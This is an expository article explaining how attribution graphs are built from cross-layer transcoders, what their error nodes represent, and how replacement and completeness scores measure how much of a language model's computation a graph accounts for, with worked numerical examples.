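# Attribution graphs and their error terms: what a replacement model shows about the original network

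## Background: language models and the substitutes built to explain them

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one output on one prompt. To draw one, researchers train a substitute for parts of the model, made of units that are easier to read, trace the steps through the substitute, and use the result to infer how the original works. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. The best-known version comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed it on an 18-layer language model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's frontier models. Because the substitute is an imperfect copy, part of a graph consists of leftover error that nobody can interpret,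 and the readable part may describe steps that the original does not take.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms that later work on attribution graphs largely adopts. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector made up of a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors in turn. Each layer adds its result to a running total at every token position, called the residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream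 as a communication channel because all layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself.

Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel. For every position, each head computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that token and the ones before it. The head then copies in a mixture of information from the positions with the most weight. The attention pattern is separable from the information the head copies, and attribution graphs cover the copying but take the pattern as given.

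The other part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It maps the vector at that position to a larger set of units, called neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. It applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value, such as one that sets negative values to zero, then turns the result back into a vector and adds it to the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes MLPs as often transforming information and retrieving facts, while attention routes information.

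Normalization rescales the residual stream before a layer uses it, which keeps the numbers within a workable range. The amount of rescaling depends on the whole vector, which makes it harder to separate one contribution from another, but for any single fixed input it is close to multiplication by a constant. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

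The residual stream is a sum, so an analyst can split it into what each component contributed. Inside the MLPs, those contributions mix and pass through thousands of nonlinear functions, and the analyst can no longer separate them cleanly.

### Why neurons make poor units, and what sparse autoencoders offer instead

Inspecting individual neurons works fairly well for some image networks but mostly does not for language models. A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Image networks also have polysemantic neurons, such as one in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Learning that a polysemantic neuron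 was active on some prompt gives an analyst very little information about what the network was computing.

A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons or dimensions. A space can hold only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. If each property occurs rarely, two with overlapping directions seldom occur together, so the confusion between them does little harm, and the network's nonlinear functions can filter out much of what remains. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in small networks trained on artificial data. Given five properties and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important properties when all five were common. As the properties became rarer,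 it represented more of them, using directions that overlapped.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which so few neurons were active at a time that superposition was impossible, and still found polysemantic neurons. They argue that the usual training objective for language models gives a better score to a neuron that covers two situations ambiguously than to one that covers a single situation cleanly.

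Researchers have searched trained models for units that are easier to interpret than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the original model's activations (the numbers inside it at some chosen point) from a much longer list of units, only a few of which may be active at once. It is trained to minimize the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the units' activity. Each unit, or feature, has a direction in the original model's activation space, and the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Analysts label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to an MLP layer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and between 512 and 131,072 features. The features were considerably easier to interpret than the neurons.

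### From what activations represent to how the network computes them

A sparse autoencoder describes the features present at one point in the network, but not how features before an MLP layer produce the features after it. That process is hard to trace because each earlier feature affects a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. An analyst can intervene on a feature and observe the effect, or approximate the effect with gradients, but either result is only known to hold for the input tested. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An experiment on one input may show that a feature for Polish last names, located before the MLP, causes a later feature to activate. The experiment does not show whether English last names would activate the later feature on another input, or whether there are inputs on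 which the Polish-surname feature is active and the later feature is not.

To address this, they used the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has many units, few of which are active at once. But it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the layer. The connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one then splits into two factors: a fixed strength, which can be calculated from the weights without running the model, and how active the earlier feature is on the present input. Connections that pass through attention also depend on the attention pattern. The fixed strengths could provide information about the layer in general, which the surname experiment could not.

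Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them about as sparse, accurate and readable as sparse autoencoders, or better. In one blind comparison they tried to interpret 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to mean much, but enough to suggest that the change of target costs nothing in readability. Transcoders have since grown. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, used *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026)

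 transcoders with 163,840 units each to study the Qwen-3 language models.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, argues that researchers, including Olah, underrated how large a change it was to go from modeling what activations represent to modeling how the network computes them. Olah asks readers to treat the note's claims with low confidence. In a model of representation, features only describe a vector. If they are readable and add up to the right vector, the description is valid, and at worst it is inconvenient for further analysis. A model of computation can also fail by reaching its output through different steps than the network does, even if its features are readable and its output is nearly right on ordinary text. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, since many procedures put a list in order and the ordered list does not reveal which one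 produced it. Two procedures that agree on ordinary text may also give different outputs on unusual text.

A transcoder has to match the original after every MLP layer, which limits how far the steps can diverge much more than matching the final answer alone would. Olah nevertheless built a small example in which they diverge.

Usually nobody can check directly whether a substitute's units match those of the language model, since the model's true units are unknown. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. These neurons are fairly readable without further analysis, so they can serve as the correct answer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the learned directions with those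 of the real neurons, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465, which is good evidence that imitating the layer's computation recovers more of its real structure than rebuilding its output does. But the transcoder still fell well short of 1, even though its output error was only about 1 percent and it had the same number of units as the layer, with the same number active. Some of the shortfall may come from neurons that are rarely active and hardly affect the error. Even so, a small output error is weak evidence that the units are the right ones.

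### The original model and its two substitutes

Work on attribution graphs involves three networks, and it is easy to mistake a fact about one for a fact about another. The original model is the trained network whose behavior researchers want to explain.

The replacement model is the original with transcoders in place of all its MLP layers. Attention and normalization run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of later ones. The replacement model can run on any text without help from the original. Its errors accumulate because each layer receives input distorted by earlier errors. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it left out prompts on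 which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident.

The local replacement model is built for a single prompt. Researchers run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors and the transcoders' reconstruction errors at each layer and position. They then fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values and add the errors back in, so the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits on that prompt exactly. These errors appear as error nodes in the attribution graph.

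This exact match is easy to overrate because it follows from the construction. Even a transcoder that always output zero would achieve it, since the correction would then supply the entire MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it farther away. Their attribution graphs describe the local replacement model, which may respond to changes differently from the original model, so the researchers perturb both and compare the results.

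### Three kinds of claim

People draw conclusions of different strength from such graphs. Three claims that someone with a nut allergy might make about a cake illustrate the difference. "There is walnut in this slice" is a presence claim, and finding one piece of walnut proves it, whatever else the slice contains. "There are no nuts in this slice" is an absence claim, which requires knowing every ingredient, so one unlabeled jar in the kitchen leaves it uncertain. "I can eat this bakery's cakes" is a generalization claim. It covers cakes not yet baked, so it depends on the bakers keeping to the same recipe when no one is checking.

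For a language model, a presence claim holds that a certain mechanism took part in producing the output on a given prompt. Finding a piece of information in the activations is not enough to establish this. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a scale from presence in the representation to an explanation of the computation, and point out that a network may not use a feature even if it can be described well in words. An absence claim holds that no mechanism of a given kind took part, for instance that no intention to mislead the user was involved in computing an answer. A generalization claim holds that the mechanism found on the tested prompts also governs the model's behavior on untested ones.

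Arguing that a model is safe requires claims about how it generalizes, because in use it will receive inputs that its testers never thought of. Barez and colleagues note that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. They list guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, but they also warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete.

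In their paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They thought the most promising route was a complete list of the model's features, which would make it possible to make claims about all of them. Since a model that represents the world will also represent deception, the useful claim is that the features for deception play no part in particular circuits. That claim would have to hold for all inputs, including inputs unlike those in training. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and its list of features is incomplete wherever error nodes carry part of the computation.

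## Building the local replacement model and its error nodes

Building a local replacement model requires a trained cross-layer transcoder and one run of the original model on the chosen prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the procedure, and several other groups have since reimplemented it. The mathematics is mostly multiplication and addition.

### Training the cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder has a set of features for each MLP layer of the original model. The features at layer $\ell$ take their input from the residual stream at that layer, written $x^{\ell}$. Each feature has an encoder vector, and the dot product of that vector with $x^{\ell}$ is the feature's preactivation, a single number. A function called JumpReLU turns preactivations into activations:

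$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the matrix of layer $\ell$'s encoder vectors. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1.5, a preactivation of 2.0 stays 2.0, while 1.4 becomes 0. Each feature has its own learned threshold.

An active feature adds to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one, using a separate decoder vector for each. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$, written $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, is therefore a sum over features from that layer and all earlier ones:

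$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder's features write to many layers because the residual stream in many models grows through the layers, so a model has to amplify a piece of information repeatedly to keep it from being drowned out. Per-layer transcoders need a feature at each of those layers, which clutters the graph. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the repeated amplification with one feature, but it needs more decoder parameters, by a factor of about half the number of layers.

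To train the transcoder, researchers run the original model on a large body of text, record what goes into and comes out of each MLP, and minimize a loss with two parts:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between the estimate and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. Without the length factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to match. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal note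 on training sparse autoencoders and related networks, sets $c$ to 4. At that value, a feature whose activation times decoder length is 0.1 has a penalty of 0.38, while products of 1 and 10 both give almost exactly 1. The penalty therefore roughly counts active features, and it falls very little when a strongly active feature becomes somewhat weaker.

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accurate reconstruction. A higher value leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse, so the amount of error in an attribution graph depends partly on how sparse the researchers wanted the features to be. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active features per token to number in the low hundreds, because graphs built from such transcoders looked interpretable in early trials.

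The jump in JumpReLU makes training difficult, because training follows slopes and a sudden jump has no useful slope. Anthropic substitutes an artificial slope for preactivations near the threshold, which allows training to move the threshold. Anthropic also adds a small penalty on features that stay inactive, which greatly reduces the number that never activate.

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. Academic groups can train smaller ones. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with about a million features for the language model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. Their transcoders explained roughly 70 to 80 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, so the remaining 20 to 30 percent would go into error nodes.

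### Freezing attention and normalization

Even after transcoders replace the MLPs, attention and normalization prevent us from dividing credit cleanly among earlier features. An attention head multiplies its attention pattern by the information it copies, and both depend on the residual stream, so the effects of two earlier features on the head's output do not simply add. Effects don't simply add under normalization either, because its divisor depends on the whole vector.

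Fixing the attention patterns and normalization divisors at the values recorded on the prompt removes both obstacles. Each attention head then copies information between positions in fixed proportions, and normalization multiplies by a constant. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extend the method to image-generating models in *DifFRACT*. LayerNorm, a type of normalization, also subtracts the vector's mean, but this step is already linear, so they freeze only the divisor.

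Freezing removes from the graph any effect that a feature has by changing where the model attends, but it leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear functions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that one can then view the replacement model as a single very large, fully connected neural network that spans all the token positions.

### Adding the error back

The transcoder's estimate still differs from the true MLP output. For each layer and each token position, researchers subtract one from the other and store the result:

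$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

The reconstruction error $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ is a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, and each error vector becomes one error node. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 170 error nodes. In the local replacement model, the output at each layer is $\hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell}$, with $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ held constant.

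The local replacement model therefore matches the original on this prompt, as a layer-by-layer argument shows. Both models start from the same token embeddings. If their residual streams agree at the input to a layer, attention gives the same result in both, because the stored patterns are the ones the original would compute. The transcoder's encoder then receives the same input as when the researchers measured the error, so the transcoder produces the same $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, and adding $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ gives $y^{\ell}$. The residual streams therefore also agree at the input to the next layer, and so on up to the logits.

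The argument depends on correcting each layer's output before the next layer uses it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls a test of transcoders "clean-input" if each encoder receives the original model's residual stream, and "error-propagating" if it receives a stream that already contains the mistakes of earlier layers. The uncorrected replacement model runs in the error-propagating way. When the local replacement model runs on the prompt it was built for, every encoder receives clean input.

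An error node has outgoing edges because its vector enters the residual stream and affects later features. It has no incoming edges because the local replacement model does not compute it from anything. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere." In the original model, the MLP computed the missing part of its output from its input, but the subtraction yields only the result. The nodes are still worth drawing because, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains, they give a more precise sense of how incomplete the explanation is.

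### Edge weights

The graph has nodes for token embeddings, active features, errors and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the linear paths between the two. To calculate $w_{s \to t}$, start with the source's decoder vector and follow it upward through the frozen model. At each layer the signal can stay where it is in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or pass through an attention head to a later position, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's copying matrix. When the signal reaches the target's layer, take its dot product with the target's encoder vector. The path strength is the total over all such routes and, for a cross-layer feature, over all the layers below the target to which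 it writes.

Suppose an attention head gives the source's position a weight of 0.5, and the source's decoder vector, after passing through the copying matrix, has a dot product of 0.8 with the target's encoder vector. This route adds 0.4 to $w_{s \to t}$. If the source's activation is 3, the route contributes 1.2 to the edge.

Paths through other features do not count toward the edge and instead appear in the graph as chains of several edges. For an error node, the calculation uses the error vector in place of the activation times the decoder vector, and for a token it uses its embedding.

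In practice, a single backward pass, the procedure used to compute slopes in training, gives the weights of all the edges into one target at once, without listing the routes one by one. This works provided that the software treats the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization divisors as constants. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for drawing these graphs, contrast this with earlier techniques. Some set each active feature to zero in turn and reran the model, which is slow. Others estimated the effect from slopes, which is faster but less accurate because the slopes passed through the model's nonlinear functions. When those functions are frozen or bridged by transcoders, the slope equals the effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a minute or two per graph for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model.

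### Why the incoming edges add up exactly

For any feature $t$, the preactivation $h_t$ is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

A feature's preactivation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, scaled by a constant. The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier MLPs and attention heads. Each MLP output is the sum of the active features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus the error. Each head's output is a fixed linear function of residual streams at earlier layers, which are sums of the same kind. Expanding all of these sums leaves only embeddings, feature outputs and errors. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each term contributes its own share of the preactivation, and that share is the edge weight. The shares add up to the full preactivation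 because the errors are included. Dunefsky and colleagues had derived a similar sum for transcoders with zero error, and noted that one could add error nodes to cover the rest.

Many transcoders also have bias terms, which add the same amount to $h_t$ whatever the input. This amount belongs to no source. Mazur and colleagues count the decoder's bias as part of the constant so that the error contains only what the transcoder failed to capture, but they note that counting it as part of the error would be mathematically equivalent. Because this choice is a convention, two groups with the same transcoder could report error nodes of different sizes.

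If a feature's preactivation exceeds the threshold, its activation equals its preactivation, so the edges into an active feature add up to its activation as well. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses this fact to extend the sum backward. An active feature's activation is a weighted sum of its sources' activations, each of which is a weighted sum of activations further back, and the expansion can continue until it reaches nodes with no incoming edges. In an attribution graph, those are the token embeddings and the error nodes. Error nodes are therefore inputs to the sum, just as the prompt's tokens are, and nothing in the graph explains them.

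### A worked example

Suppose for simplicity that an MLP outputs a single number, which is 1.00 on some input. The transcoder has two active features. Feature A has an activation of 3 and a decoder value of 0.2, so it supplies 0.60. Feature B has an activation of 0.5 and a decoder value of 0.5, so it supplies 0.25. Together they give 0.85, so the error is 0.15.

A later feature, C, reads this output with a weight of 2 and has no other inputs. The path strength from A to C is 0.2 times 2, or 0.4, and multiplying by A's activation of 3 gives an edge of 1.2. The edge from B is 0.5 and the edge from the error node is 0.3. The three edges add up to 2.0, which is what C would receive if it read the original output of 1.00 directly. In the local replacement model, A therefore supplied 60 percent of C's preactivation, and the error node, which nobody can interpret, supplied 15 percent.

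With a bad transcoder, A might supply 0.10, B nothing and the error 0.90. The edges would then be 0.2, 0 and 1.8, which still add up to 2.0. A third transcoder might have two quite different features that supply 0.50 each, with no error. The sum is 2.0 in every case, so we can't use it to tell which division, if any, corresponds to steps that the original model takes.

### An exact match by construction

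The two models' outputs would match even if the transcoder always gave zero, so the match is no more informative than the sum. While tracing a graph, Mazur and colleagues' software skips the transcoder when computing an MLP's output and returns the original MLP's stored output, which is the same value on that input. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits through the original model's own neurons. Its replacement model changes only the backward pass, so the output matches the original's even though the replacement model contains no learned features.

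Checking for an exact match helps find programming errors. Mazur and colleagues compared FLUX.1, a model that turns noise into an image in four steps, with its local replacement on 512 prompts. When they made the substitution at the last step, the two models' results had an average similarity of 1.0000, where 1 means that the results point in the same direction. When they made it at the first step, the average was 0.985. They attribute the difference to numerical rounding, which the remaining steps amplify. A much larger gap would have suggested a mistake in the code, but the comparison can't show whether the features are the right ones.

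Evidence about the features must come from measurements whose results the construction doesn't guarantee. Researchers use scores to summarize how much of the graph runs through features rather than error nodes. They also change features inside the original model and observe the effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku to be tested by such interventions.

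### Away from the recorded prompt

Ameisen and colleagues aptly compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, but the comparison may suggest a closer fit than the construction guarantees. The usual Taylor approximation matches a function's slope as well as its value at the chosen point, so it stays accurate for small steps. The local replacement model is certain to match only the value. Its response to a change in an MLP's input comes from the transcoder, which is trained to give the right outputs on the training text but not directly trained to change at the right rate. How well the replacement model agrees with the original near the prompt therefore has to be measured.

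In the worked example, the error stored for the first input can be wrong for another. On a second input, A supplies 0.50 and B supplies 0.30, so the features give 0.80, while the original MLP gives 0.70. Adding the old error of 0.15 brings the local replacement model's output to 0.95.

| | First input | Second input, old error | Second input, new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
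| Supplied by B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Error | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| MLP output in the local replacement model | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Preactivation of C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The old correction makes the transcoder less accurate here, off by 0.25 instead of the 0.10 it would have been without any correction. If C has a threshold of 1.5, it is also active with the old error but inactive with the new one. Between the two inputs, the features' combined output fell by 0.05 while the original's fell by 0.30, so the transcoder missed most of the change, which the perfect match on the first input did not reveal.

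Researchers therefore have to measure the error separately for every input, along with the attention patterns and normalization divisors. This takes only one more run of the original model. But they can't know the error for a prompt until the original model has processed it, so bounding the error on prompts nobody has run would need a separate argument.

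## Measuring how much of the behavior a graph accounts for

A local replacement model reproduces the original model's output however bad its transcoders are, so researchers need other ways to measure how much of the computation the features account for. They commonly use five measures, which apply to different networks. Reconstruction error compares each transcoder's output with that of the MLP it replaces, using input from the original model. Top-token agreement and KL divergence compare the original model's predictions with those of the uncorrected replacement model. The replacement score and the completeness score are calculated from the attribution graph, so they describe the local replacement model on one prompt.

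### How closely each layer's output matches

The normalized reconstruction error is the average squared length of the error vector divided by the average squared length of the true output:

$$\text{nMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The error is 0 for a perfect transcoder and 1 for one that always outputs zero. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses this form. Mazur and colleagues divide by the variance of the outputs instead, so a transcoder that always outputs the average has an error of 1. One minus that ratio is the explained variance. Dividing by the variance gives a larger error for the same transcoder if the average output is far from zero, so figures from different groups are not always comparable.

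Ameisen and colleagues reported an error of about 11.5 percent for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token. The error on Claude 3.5 Haiku was nearly twice as high, at 21.7 percent with 235 active features, even though its transcoder had three times as many features in total. If these are ratios of squared lengths, as in the formula above, the typical error vector was about a third as long as the MLP output in the 18-layer model and nearly half as long in Haiku.

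A low error applies only to the quantity that the substitute was trained to reproduce. Der and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Its error was 0.097 on these averages but 1.799 on the activations at individual tokens, which is worse than always outputting zero. The measure also weights every direction in the residual stream equally. An error vector of length 1 has no effect if no later component reads that direction, while one of length 0.1 can activate a feature whose encoder is very sensitive to it.

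### How closely the predictions match

Top-token agreement is the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original rank the same next token first. It was 50 percent for the 18-layer model on the filtered prompts used by Ameisen and colleagues, who call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can badly damage the result.

KL divergence compares the full probability distributions. If the original gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the replacement model gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

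$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Top-token agreement and KL divergence can rank substitutes in opposite orders. Suppose the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. A substitute that gives them 0.4 and 0.6 has the wrong top token, but its KL divergence is only 0.08. A substitute that gives "cat" 0.99 and "dog" 0.01 has the right top token and a KL divergence of 1.18.

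### The influence matrix

To judge a whole graph, we need to know how much each node contributes to the output along all paths, direct and indirect. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same node. This gives a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. The shares for each feature or output node sum to 1. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so their rows contain only zeros.

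The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If $t$ takes 0.5 of its input from $u$, and $u$ takes 0.4 of its input from $s$, the path from $s$ through $u$ to $t$ has a strength of 0.2. Adding up all the two-step paths from $s$ to $t$ amounts to multiplying the matrix by itself:

$$(A^2)_{ts} = \sum_u A_{tu}\, A_{us}$$

In the same way, $A^3$ covers the three-step paths. The total over paths of every length is the influence matrix:

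$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path has more than some number $n$ of steps, and every power of $A$ beyond $A^n$ is zero. If $I$ is the identity matrix, then

$$(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^n) = I - A^{n+1} = I$$

because all the other terms cancel. The long sum in the second pair of brackets is $I + B$. It is therefore the inverse of $I - A$, which gives

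$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Inverting one matrix gives the total strength of the paths between every pair of nodes. If the graph has several output tokens, researchers average the tokens' rows of $B$, weighting each row by its token's probability.

The calculation is equivalent to a random walk backward through the graph. The walk starts at the output and moves to one of its sources, with a probability equal to that source's share. It continues in the same way until it reaches a node with no incoming edges, which must be a token or an error node. A node's influence on the output is the probability that the walk passes through it.

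### Replacement and completeness

The replacement score is the probability that this walk ends at a token rather than an error node. Equivalently, it is the share of total path strength carried by paths that run from the prompt to the output and pass only through features.

The completeness score measures the share of each feature and output node's direct input that does not come from error nodes. It averages these shares across the graph, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

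For example, a graph might have a single output, a logit that gets 0.8 of its input from feature F2 and 0.2 from an error node. F2 gets 0.7 of its input from feature F1 and 0.3 from another error node, and F1 gets all of its input from a token. The only path from the token to the logit has a strength of 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is the replacement score. The error nodes account for the other 0.44, of which 0.20 reaches the logit directly and 0.24 goes through F2.

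For the completeness score, the logit has a weight of 1 and each feature has a weight equal to its influence:

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| F2 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Total | 2.36 | | 1.92 |

Completeness is 1.92 divided by 2.36, or about 0.81. It is much higher than the replacement score because completeness gives more "partial credit," as Ameisen and colleagues put it. F1 counts as fully explained, even though nearly half of the logit's input traces back to errors.

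The difference between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the number of steps. If every node in a chain takes 20 percent of its input from errors, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

Path length probably explains much of the difference between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues published graphs made with each kind of transcoder for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone." Each set of transcoders had 10 million features.

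| | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

We would expect the large gap in replacement and the very small gap in completeness if the two graphs covered each step about equally well but the per-layer graph had more steps. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. Across the test set, Ameisen and colleagues found that changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change of method. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

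Shorter paths raise the replacement score even if the original model uses a longer one. In the capital-city analogy, the per-layer graph has a seven-step path of Copenhagen features only. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this path into features at layer 1, which also hides a pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has this pattern too, the higher-scoring graph is less faithful to the model.

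Neither score depends on whether anyone can tell what the features mean. A graph built from all of the original model's neurons would have no reconstruction error and a replacement score of 1, but it would be very hard to read.

### What absolute values hide

Suppose a feature receives +3 from one source, −2 from another and +1 from an error node. Its net input is 2, and the absolute values sum to 6. The error is half of the net input but one sixth of the absolute total. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values, which would make the error's share a quarter.

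All three fractions are correct descriptions of the same node. One sixth is the error's share of everything that pushes the feature up or down. One half is how much of the net input would disappear without the error. Measured by absolute values, a graph can therefore look nearly complete at a node where large positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the error makes up much of what remains. It can also look mostly incomplete at a node where the errors cancel each other. Errors of +5 and −5 next to a feature's contribution of +2 make up five sixths of the absolute total and none of the net.

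The result also depends on what researchers sum before taking absolute values. Mazur and colleagues keep their graphs of image models small by summing each feature's contributions over all positions. A feature that contributes +5 at one position and −4 at another then has a single edge of 1, whereas the separate edges have a total absolute weight of 9. This raises every other source's share.

### Signed shares in an image model

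Mazur and colleagues also report signed shares. They took 86 features of the image generator FLUX.1 as targets and divided the input-dependent part of each target's preactivation among its direct sources. Some targets are in the part of the network that processes the text prompt, and others are in the part that processes the image. The average shares, in percent, were as follows.

| | Text targets | Image targets |
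|---|---|---|
| Features | 84.1 | 46.1 |
| Error nodes | 3.5 | 30.1 |
| Model inputs | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Contributions too small to record | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Lost in pruning | 5.8 | 4.4 |

Features supply most of the value of the text targets but less than half that of the image targets. Mazur and colleagues therefore advise treating a graph of an image target as accounting for about half of the target's value.

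Part of the 30 percent comes from a computing limit rather than from the transcoders. The software stops after 1,000 backward passes per graph and counts any feature whose inputs it has not traced by then as error, so more computing time would reduce that part. However, the shares cover only the last step into each target. The features that supply 84 percent of a text target may have errors among their own inputs, so a score that followed the paths all the way back could be lower. The targets also came from the researchers' case studies, so they are not a random sample of features.

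### Comparing scores across projects

Draye and colleagues trained transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2 with CLT-Forge, their open-source library, and report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. A GPT-2 graph for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" has a replacement score of 0.77.

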